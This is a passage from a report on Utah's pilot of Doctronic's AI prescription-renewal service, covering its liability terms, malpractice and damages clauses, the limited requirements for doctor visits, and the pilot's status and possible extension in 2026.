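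Utah has since acted on part of this by publishing the May results and beginning an independent evaluation. It also lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. The required visits for blood thinners, long-term prednisone and chlorthalidone preserve some contact with a doctor, but only for a few drugs.

Liability is less settled. Each renewal carries the name of a human prescriber, but the agreement protects that person from state discipline if they rely on the AI and have no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but the office found a claim in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient's fees would exceed $200 only after more than 50 renewals in six months.

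The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for its AI. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said courts have not yet worked out whether the company would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs the prescription.

### Where the pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service, or the state had kept phase one going longer than the agreement required. The independent review had begun, and the AI office had set up a joint working group with the Board.

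On 12 October 2026, Yesil still cited the May figures and described reduced oversight as a plan. By then, other companies in Utah's programme were moving into refills for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne, and the state had asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Doctronic's first twelve months ended later that October. To continue, the company had to request an extension at least 30 days before that date, and the office had to decide whether the evidence justified one.
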